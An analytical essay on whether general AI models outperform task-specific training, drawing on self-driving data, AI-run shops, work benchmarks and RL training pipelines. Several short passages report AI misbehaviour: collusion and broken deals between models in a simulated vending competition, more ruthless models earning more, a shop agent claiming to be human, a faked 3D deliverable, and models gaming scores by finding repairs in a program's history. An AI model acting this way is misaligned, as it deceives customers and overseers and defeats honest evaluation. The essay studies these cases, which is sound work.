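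The same scarcity affects learning. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation, each of which arises on average once in a billion miles. One might be a child chasing a ball across an icy road, and another a mattress falling from a lorry. If they arise independently, the chance that a fleet has met a particular kind at least once after *m* miles is

1 − e^(−*m*/1,000,000,000)

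| Miles driven | Average examples of each kind | Kinds met at least once | Kinds never met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 million | 0.27 | 238 | 762 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 632 | 368 |
| 3 billion | 3 | 950 | 50 |
| 30 billion | 30 | 1,000 | 0 |

After 271 million miles, the fleet has never encountered about three-quarters of the dangerous situations. Even 30 billion miles would provide only about 30 examples of each kind, the same as the number of cases of the very rare disease discussed earlier. Waymo says its cars drive over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 30 billion miles would take more than 140 years. A fleet a hundred times larger would need less than a year and a half. A company with millions of customer cars therefore has a real advantage, if it can find the relevant seconds in its recordings.

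A car could also have a good safety record without being able to handle most of these situations. If it crashed every time it met one of the 762 unfamiliar kinds, this would add only 0.76 crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes. The average crash rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a system can handle unfamiliar situations, even though these may cause most of the remaining crashes.

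The example probably exaggerates the problem, because it assumes that a car must learn each kind of situation separately. A car that has learned to brake for pedestrians will usually brake for a child, whether or not there is a ball. The shortage of data is worst where a situation requires something the car can't learn from ordinary traffic, such as obeying a firefighter's hand signals instead of a green light, and there even a specialist system has to generalise.

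Simulation can make rare situations common. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that surrounds the tested car with realistic traffic to uncover dangerous events its designers had not listed. In this simulator, the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The software had perfect information about the objects around it, so the crashes came from its decisions about what to do rather than from errors in detecting those objects.

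*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same system in simulation and on a track. It passed 6 of 14 tests of driving skill and crashed about once every 330 miles. A complete driving system that anyone can download therefore performs far worse than Waymo's, although these crash rates come from simulation and are not directly comparable with road data. Waymo's years of recorded driving, testing and engineering presumably account for much of the difference.

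A simulator still has to represent how people behave when something strange happens, and developers lack recordings of such moments. They can simulate a driver who reverses down a slip road, but they have to guess how the drivers behind will react. Broad pretraining offers another source of information, because the internet has many pictures and descriptions of things that a fleet may never have recorded.

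### Where pretrained models come in

Hwang and colleagues' system, EMMA, starts with Gemini, which has already learned from text and images. It works in five steps:

1. Cameras around the car provide video. A navigation program adds a command such as "turn left", and the system writes the car's recent positions as ordinary text.

2. The model describes the scene, including the weather and the type of road.

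3. It lists the objects that could affect the car, with their coordinates, and describes what each is doing.

4. It chooses one of 12 general decisions, such as keeping to a low speed.

5. It writes the car's future positions as pairs of numbers, which other software converts into steering, acceleration and braking.

Hwang and colleagues summarise the process as

(rationale, path) = *G*(command, past positions, video)

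where *G* is Gemini after fine-tuning on driving records. The path needs no human labels, because the record shows where the car went next. To produce examples of the reasoning, the researchers used existing perception and prediction models to pick out the important objects, and Gemini to describe them. EMMA therefore learned partly from the output of the specialised components that it might one day replace.

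EMMA set a new record for planning a path on nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, and it also did well at detecting objects. Training it on path planning, object detection and road layout together improved its performance on all three. Hwang and colleagues therefore call it a generalist, but they mean a generalist within driving. It had learned from a large volume of driving data, and more driving data improved its planning further.

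A test on recorded scenes is much easier than driving. The test compares the system's path with the one a person took, so a mistake never puts the car in a worse position. Hwang and colleagues also say that EMMA could not use lidar or radar, needed more computation than conventional models and would require expensive simulation to test properly. EMMA was a research project and was not the software used in Waymo's taxis.

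In December 2025, Waymo described a similar combination as part of its main system. Its "foundation model" is a large model that supports several parts of its driving technology. One part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data to react quickly. Another, a vision-language model based on Gemini and fine-tuned on Waymo's driving data, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle that leaves the lane technically open. A third uses both to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths for the car. Waymo trains smaller models, which can run fast enough in a car, to imitate the large ones.

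In February 2026 Waymo described a "world model", which generates a driving scene and shows how it changes as the car moves. Waymo built the model from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a wide range of video, and adapted it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. It can simulate things Waymo's cars have probably rarely recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Here the driving system still learns by practising the task, but a broadly pretrained model generates the practice material. Wayve, by contrast, trained its first world model, GAIA-1, on thousands of hours of its own driving in London.

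These methods could help with rare situations, but the videos they generate can look convincing and still be inaccurate. A world model trained on many films may produce a realistic tornado but get the distance a car slides on wet leaves wrong. Developers can check such details against real drives only for situations they have recorded, so the simulation is hardest to verify in the rare situations where it would be most useful.

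### Timing and method

The timing supports Ngo. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, the month after he published his argument. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind people would report to the police in its first million driverless miles. According to Jang's summary of Waymo's research, its rate of injury crashes by 7.1 million miles was 80% lower than that of human drivers. EMMA appeared later, and even it depended on large amounts of driving data. No developer has published a comparable road record for a general model with little training in driving.

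However, the two approaches did not have an equal chance. Companies spent billions of dollars and more than a decade on task-specific systems, while nobody could responsibly send a general model into traffic to see whether it had learned to drive from the internet. Even with money and data, not every task-specific effort succeeded. Cruise, a General Motors company that also ran driverless taxis, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Ngo was right about which approach would succeed first, but the result is weaker evidence of how well a general model would have done with the same support.

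The distinction between task-specific training and generalisation has become much less clear in self-driving. Waymo now uses general models to interpret unusual scenes and to generate practice scenarios. Its published safety figures combine results from many versions of its software, so they can't be used to work out how much Gemini or Genie contributed. Waymo's system almost certainly couldn't drive safely without its driving data. Removing broad pretraining might do less harm, since Waymo's cars already had fewer crashes than human drivers before the company described these models. The harm would probably be greatest in new cities, bad weather and strange situations, where the fleet has the least experience.

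## Tests and trials on broad and unfamiliar work

Ngo's prediction about broad jobs is harder to test than his prediction about driving, because no statistic measures how well AI performs as a chief executive, as crash rates do for driving. The closest evidence comes from smaller jobs. Researchers have put general models in charge of shops and simulated companies, given them freelance projects and research questions, and had them play games without explaining the rules.

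### Running a shop

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a general model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company whose AI agents run vending machines in several offices. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), these agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and can pay Andon Labs to restock the machines.

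The second part of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) recounts that the model running a shop in the first phase lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and added shops in New York and London. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable, although people could still manipulate the AI and it still made legal errors. Anthropic had also improved the tools, so the profit doesn't show how much better the model itself had become.

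In April 2026, Andon Labs went on to give Luna, an agent built on Claude models, $100,000 and control of a real shop in San Francisco. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that Luna handles the banking, accounts, purchasing, prices and staff rota. After five months, just over $60,000 remained. The shop had taken in about $20,000 in sales, roughly what Andon Labs had paid Anthropic to use its models. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

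Luna was also a lax manager. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), it wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, so an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts kept the job for months. Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Andon Labs also had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law.

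Without a similar shop under a human manager, we can't tell how much of the financial loss was Luna's fault. The rent is $7,500 a month, so five months' rent alone is almost twice the shop's revenue, and many new shops lose money at first. The lost policy is more informative, because it had nothing to do with the location or the rent.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had similar trouble. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona, an agent then running on Google's Gemini, spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget in about a month and made $5,700 in sales. Mona arranged electricity, advertised for staff and got permits for outdoor seating. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limit on how much text the model could take in at once, which left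 Mona with no record of an old order once it dropped out of that text.

The café was still losing money in November, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), even though Andon Labs had switched Mona to a newer OpenAI model. Mona had found that unsold pastries were going to waste, so it stopped ordering fresh food, and people who came in for lunch left. If the report is accurate, the mistake is understandable, since the accounts record wasted pastries but not customers who leave without buying anything.

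In both businesses, the agents did fairly well at tasks with a clear end, such as getting a permit or posting a job advertisement, but worse at work that lasted months and depended on earlier events. This fits Ngo's later view that variety, scarce data and long time spans are difficult for the same reason. But the general models had plenty of relevant knowledge, and better record-keeping might fix some of their failures without them generalising any better.

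### Simulated companies

Simulations allow repeated trials, which a real shop can't offer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model manages stock and prices, copes with delays, and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. The score is an average over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year.

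In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on the same simulated street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182. Competition reduces what each machine can earn, so this balance isn't directly comparable with $63,000, but the gap suggests there is still a lot of room for improvement.

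Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more profit. This result may not hold in a real shop, where mistreated staff can resign and cheated customers can complain. A model's score in a simulation depends partly on which of these consequences the designers included.

One experiment came closer to Ngo's example by putting a model in a chief executive's role. *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (Mudassir, Munir and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with 344 people, including students and bank executives, in a simulation of the US car industry. Each round represented a year, and players made strategic decisions to try to increase their company's value without being fired by a virtual board. GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, but was fired sooner than the best students were. The researchers attributed this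 to sudden shocks, such as a market collapse during a pandemic.

The simulation leaves out most of what makes the job broad. Players don't have to work out which facts matter, persuade a reluctant colleague or decide whom to trust. The simulation also removes the shortage of data, because the program calculates the result of a decision almost at once. A developer could have a small network play the game millions of times, as AlphaZero played chess, and that network might well beat GPT-4o. The experiment is therefore better evidence about strategy games than about running a car company.

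### Professional tasks and freelance projects

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks. In one, an account manager has to prepare a quote for medical equipment from a client's request and a price list. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the usual score is the share of tasks on which they rate the AI's work as better or equally good.

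Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the website Upwork, at a median price of $200. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. One project requires a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares these two tests with APEX-Agents, a test made by the company Mercor. The table shows the best scores as of February 2026.

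| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Mostly research and writing | Banking, consulting and corporate law | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what is necessary | Much more than is necessary | Only what is necessary |
| Best score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The difference between 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index may be due more to the type of output than to breadth. Output is the clearest difference between the two tests. GDPval mostly requires text, spreadsheets and slides, whereas the Remote Labor Index requires animations and 3D models, and AI models are generally weaker at visual work than at text. Both tests supply all the necessary information and neither involves any discussion with the client, so the Remote Labor Index is less broad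 than its use of whole projects suggests.

APEX-Agents is the only one of the three that makes the AI search through irrelevant files and half-finished projects. Its tasks are the shortest, yet its best score was far below GDPval's. The lower score might reflect the difficulty of finding the relevant information, but Mercor also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI models and grades the answers against a list of required facts. So this comparison can't isolate the effect of breadth either.

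GDPval covers a broad range of work, but its individual tasks are fairly narrow. A model could complete every account management task in the test and still be unable to do the job, which includes noticing that a client is unhappy and deciding what to do about it. GPT-5.5's later score of 84.9%, reported in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, therefore doesn't mean that AI can do most of the jobs the test covers.

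Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly from a best of 2.5% in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on 10 November, or about 99 of the 240 projects, with a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%.

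In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) had warned of such surprises. He argued that when AI can barely do a task, a straight-line projection from its current scores could put success decades away, even though scores often rise suddenly.

Part of the increase came from giving the models more resources. By July they had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on a project, which is three-quarters of the median freelancer's price. Most of its attempts still failed.

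The failures are only partly related to breadth. In Scale AI's analysis of early results, 45.6% of failed projects were of poor quality. About 15% were inconsistent, such as one showing a house whose design changed from one view to another. Consistency is more relevant to Ngo's argument because it requires the AI to keep an overall picture in mind, much as he said he had to when writing an essay.

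The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed level or rose slightly with the time a project had taken a person. This may not count against Ngo's expectation that AI will manage short tasks first, because a project that takes a freelancer 30 hours may take a model a few minutes. The shops are a better test of long time spans, because the agents have to deal with the consequences of their earlier decisions.

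The Remote Labor Index also shows how hard it is to produce scored practice for this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human evaluators on older models, but its scores for two newer models were 2.3 and 2.9 times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed, which someone could notice only by opening the 3D file. A system trained against a judge that didn't check the file would learn to make more convincing fakes.

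*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI performance rose gradually across a wide range of text-based work tasks. The study covered more than 6,000 tasks and used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. It found little sign of sudden jumps on small groups of tasks, which would be expected if AI improved mainly by mastering one task after another. The broad, gradual rise fits the idea that general ability carries over between tasks, but training on many kinds of work at once could produce the same pattern.

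### Messy tasks and open-ended research

None of these tests measures breadth directly. The nearest thing to a measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives tasks one point for each of 16 properties that make real work messy, such as an environment that changes while the AI is working, mistakes that it can't undo and information that it has to seek out.

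Each extra point for messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict, but AI had improved at about the same rate on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. The average task scored only 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Running a company would presumably score at least as high, which is well outside the range they measured.

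Messiness is also different from breadth. A bomb disposal robot's job is narrow but messy, because its mistakes can be irreversible, while a general knowledge quiz covers many subjects without being messy. To measure the effect of breadth, a researcher could ask for the same final product each time, such as a one-page recommendation, and vary how many separate subjects the AI has to understand to write it.

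AA-Briefcase, a test from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, consists of projects that represent several weeks of work, with many linked tasks and thousands of files. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, rated about 90 points higher on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 45 points lower on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, which has self-contained tasks. On the usual rating scale, Astra would win about 63% of comparisons with Sol on the long projects and 44% on the self-contained tasks. A model can therefore improve at large projects while doing worse at small ones. Astra's lower GDPval rating may reflect less effort rather than lost ability, because it took about half as many steps as Sol on those tasks.

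*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports two case studies in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, ended in much the same way.

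Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their own question. But the pattern makes sense, because an agent can run its code to see whether it works and has no similar check on whether an experiment answers the question convincingly. People mostly learn to judge that from years of criticism by other researchers, much of it never written down.

### Games with unknown rules

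ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly an AI can learn something unfamiliar. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the AI plays a series of simple turn-based games without instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The games require only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what an object is.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and found that people could solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. The number of actions measures how much experience a player needed, which is close to what Ngo meant by adapting with little further training.

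When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Claude Opus 5 later reached about 30%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% the same day with another harness, called Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions using OpenAI's own methods.

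Comparing Opus 4.6's 0.50% with Astra's 99.9% would therefore mix progress in the models with a change in how much they can remember. A fair comparison would give Opus 4.6 similar help. The 62.7% score is the better guide to progress since March. The 99.9% is still meaningful, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and it better reflects what the whole system can do.

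With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is some of the best evidence for Ngo's fourth premise, that an AI can apply general skills to new tasks with little further training. It also shows that AI models no longer always need far more experience than people. The result would be less impressive if OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games, because these games would then have been less unfamiliar.

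However, the games are narrow. Nothing outside a game matters, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a definite end. They resemble the very rare disease more than the company, because they have little data but aren't broad. ARC Prize says that the test doesn't represent the complexity of the real world and that Astra's score doesn't make it an AGI. A system that can work out a new game in a few minutes might still run a café badly, because the rules keep changing and many results never appear on a screen.

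### Specialist competitors

A proper test of Ngo's claim must include models trained directly for the task as well as general models. The shop and café trials used only general models, and the July leaderboard for the Remote Labor Index lists only general models and agent products built on them. These results show how far general models have come with broad work, but not whether models trained directly for it would have done better or worse.

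StochasticGoose, a system close to a specialist, won an earlier contest on preview games for ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 12.58%. It was a small image network that learned by trial and error, while playing, which actions would change the screen. We can't compare its score with Opus 4.6's 0.50% on the March test because the preview used different games. Still, the result shows that direct training on an unfamiliar task can be competitive when the task is narrow and the system can easily try many actions.

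Vending-Bench would suit a fuller comparison between specialist and general models. A developer could train a specialist on millions of simulated years, then test it both in the simulator and with a real vending machine. The specialist would probably set prices and order stock very well, but it would also have to read suppliers' emails and notice when a supplier was lying, which would be very difficult without broad pretraining in language. If it beat a general model in the simulator but did worse than that model with the real machine, the result would support Ngo's argument much better than another high score from a general model.

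Training a model directly on running a real shop is barely possible, because five months of trading give one result and a developer would need thousands. Ngo could fairly reply that he predicted the lack of specialists, since he thought training one would take a herculean effort. That is a reasonable explanation for the shop, but a weaker one for simulated businesses, where practice is easy to get. Developers may instead see more profit in improving a general model that they can sell to everyone.

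The general models in these tests aren't pure examples of generalisation either. *GPT-6 Astra*, from OpenAI, credits the model's professional work partly to "targeted training for professional environments". If Astra or a successor becomes the first AI to run a business well, how far that shows generalisation will depend on how much of the ability came from practising business tasks.

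## What the training of frontier models shows

Many models, like GPT-6 Astra, have been trained on professional tasks. Developers now train general models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specific tasks in programming, web research and office work. A good result from such a model may therefore support either of Ngo's two approaches.

### From web text to scored practice

The fullest accounts of this training come from companies that let anyone download their models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained two generations of general models, in roughly these steps:

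1. The model learns to predict text. DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents for V4, about a hundred times as many as GPT-3 had.

2. Towards the end of this stage, DeepSeek adds data that resemble the intended work, such as records of AI agents writing software.

3. DeepSeek fine-tunes copies of the model on examples from particular fields.

4. Each copy practises in RL environments. Software can score most reasoning and programming tasks, while a language model grades open-ended work against written criteria.

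5. DeepSeek combines what the copies have learned into one model.

In the fourth step, the model attempts each task many times. If *R_i* is the score of attempt *i*, DeepSeek's method gives that attempt the value

*A_i* = *R_i* − (average score of all attempts at the task)

Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if the attempt has a positive value and less likely if the value is negative. If 2 of 64 attempts succeed, each success has a value of about 0.97 and each failure about −0.03. If all 64 fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

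Practice therefore only works on tasks that the model can already do occasionally. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, report that several wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Those first successes have to come from earlier training. AlphaZero could start chess with random moves because every game ends in a result, but a network with random parameters would never repair a program by chance, so heavy practice at software repair depends on broad pretraining.

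DeepSeek's reinforcement learning budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of its pretraining cost. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which describes a general model from Xiaomi, lists far more practice tasks than DeepSeek did a month earlier. The table counts only tasks in which the model acts over several steps.

| Type of task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Programming and running code | 30,575 | 120,000 |
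| Searching for information | 50,275 | 150,000 |
| Using other tools | 4,417 | 50,000 |

### How developers make the tasks

Programming tasks are the easiest to produce in bulk, because programmers have already published both the faults and the repairs. The analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) explain the process in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, using a public collection called SWE-rebench. Its makers started with 450,000 proposed changes to programs. A language model worked out how to install each program, and the makers kept a task only if at least one test failed before the repair and all the failing tests passed afterwards. That left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the proposed changes.

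For other work, developers often have to invent the task. To build one of its general tasks, DeepSeek has an AI agent collect data on things like hotels and restaurants, write small programs to look things up, and then write a problem and a program that checks the answer. One problem is to plan a three-day trip in which the budget for meals depends on the price of the hotel. Finding a good plan is hard, but a computer can check one quickly.

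Office work has much less public data, since companies keep their files private. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean company Upstage dealt with this. Upstage's software turns public data from 11 industries into spreadsheets and reports that an employee might receive, and writes an assignment and scoring criteria. It discards any assignment that contradicts the attached files. For harder tasks, it creates a folder of company files, spreads the evidence among them, and rejects any task that a model could solve from one obvious file.

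Upstage's new model scored 86.8 out of 100 on the company's own test of Korean office work, up from 3.4 for its previous model. On APEX-Agents, Mercor's test in banking, consulting and law, the score rose only from 2.4 to 16.6. The two tests have different scoring systems, and the new model was also more than twice as large, but the contrast is what one would expect if training helps most with tasks that resemble the training tasks. Upstage removed material that overlapped with its tests, but a test can share its style and methods with the training tasks without sharing any questions.

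Professionals score a model's answers where neither a program nor public data is adequate. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes Alice Chiao, an emergency doctor who works through Mercor. She asks a model questions based on cases from her career, and she and other doctors grade the answers against criteria they have agreed on. This gives the model scored practice in medicine, but the scores reflect doctors' opinions of its answers and don't measure what happens to patients.

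A model can also learn to get a high score without doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried more about this than about any other flaw. For instance, a model that has to repair a program may find the real repair in the program's later history, so Upstage deletes that history before training.

### What the practice costs

Specialised start-ups, older data companies such as Mercor and Surge, and the developers' own staff all build environments. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 start-ups. They believe that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites and that Anthropic uses more than a dozen suppliers. These are analysts' estimates, as are most of the prices below, which come from Barber and Denain.

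| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| One task with its scoring rule | $200–2,000 |
| A copy of an ordinary website | $20,000 |
| A good copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| Computation to train on one task over its lifetime | $2,400 |

The last figure comes from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. It assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, which cost $480 at $15 per million tokens, and that a developer uses each task in five training runs. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading developers that cheap ones cost more in the end. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) estimates that computation for a hard programming task costs $10 to $1,000.

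No leading developer publishes its spending on environments. The best-known figure comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. That is small compared with spending on computing. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

The suppliers' business has grown quickly. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. About 91% came from companies that build general models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its experts. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*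 (2026). Much of this money pays for grading and testing, not just environments. The same is true of the $500 million a year that China's six largest AI developers reportedly spend with American data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

Redwood Research calculates that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. Divided evenly among 1,000 occupations, that would be 1,000 environments each, whereas AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess. A thousand environments can't cover an occupation if the model has to learn each situation separately. Developers who spend money this way are betting that pretraining has already supplied most of the skill, or that practice at one task helps with others. So the spending is weaker evidence against generalisation than Dwarkesh Patel's argument implies.

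### One specialist per field, then one model

Training one model on every kind of task at once can make it better at some and worse at others. Several developers therefore train a specialist model for each field and then train a single general model to imitate the specialists, a process called distillation.

For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search, all from the same pretrained model. These models then generated worked examples to train the final model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a model trained on those examples performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

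DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers and Solar Open 2 had twelve, and in both cases the general model learned by a different method. The student writes its own answer to a problem, and the teacher for that field works out how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token at every point. If *S*(*v*) is the student's probability for token *v* and *T*(*v*) is the teacher's, training reduces the quantity

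Σ *S*(*v*) · ln(*S*(*v*)/*T*(*v*))

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The quantity is zero when student and teacher agree. If the student is evenly split between two tokens and the teacher prefers the first by 90% to 10%, it is about 0.51. The student thus gets corrections at the points where it goes wrong, which it would not get from copying the teacher's finished answers.

Xiaomi's model is a useful example because the company published scores for both the teachers and the student.

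| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
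| BrowseComp (difficult web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

One model came close to or slightly exceeded the specialists in mathematics, programming and customer service. In web research it gained only about a third of the teacher's advantage, and its creative writing declined. On the science questions and creative writing, the best teacher was the model's own earlier version, so no specialist seems to have improved on it there.

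The exact method may not matter much. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned training on the teachers' own answers works equally well and that simply merging the specialists' parameters recovers most of the gain.

Distillation can also pass on a specialist's loss of general ability. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, fine-tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers in chemistry, physics and several languages, using methods that let the specialists drift from the original model to different degrees. They then trained a new student on worked solutions written by each specialist. Across 27 evaluations, the balance between skill in the field and general ability was nearly the same in specialist and student, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Narrow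 specialists produced narrow students, even when the two belonged to different model families. The specialists learned from answers, not by reinforcement learning, so the result may not apply fully to DeepSeek's or Xiaomi's teachers.

A model built this way can do a wide range of tasks, but it acquired many of its skills through task-specific training. It looks rather like Drexler's collection of services in one set of parameters. The specialists are not purely task-specific either, because they all start from the same broad pretraining.

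### Whether practice carries over

If training on one task improves performance on others, a developer can improve a model at tasks for which it has no training environment. Some of the clearest tests of whether this happens compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on worked solutions, using the same tasks for both.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game and on navigating a city, then tested it under changed rules. In the card game, the player combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model had learned to give compass directions and now had to say "left" or "right". The table gives its accuracy under the new rules.

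| Task | Before this training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning on solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

Reinforcement learning improved performance under rules the model had not practised, while fine-tuning on solutions made it worse. The fine-tuned model's navigation performance probably collapsed because it kept giving compass directions. The rule changes were small and within a single task, though, and the gain in the card game was only 3.5 points. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning worked only after some fine-tuning, because without it the model did not follow instructions well enough.

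In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other fields. They compared more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. They then trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on mathematics, using the same problems but different training methods. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, whereas copies trained on worked solutions often lost general ability.

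Results also depend on the field. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the model was trained on other fields. Improvement in logic, simulation and tables mostly required training in the same field. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the first three fields are common in pretraining data, so almost any further training helps the model use what it learned in pretraining.

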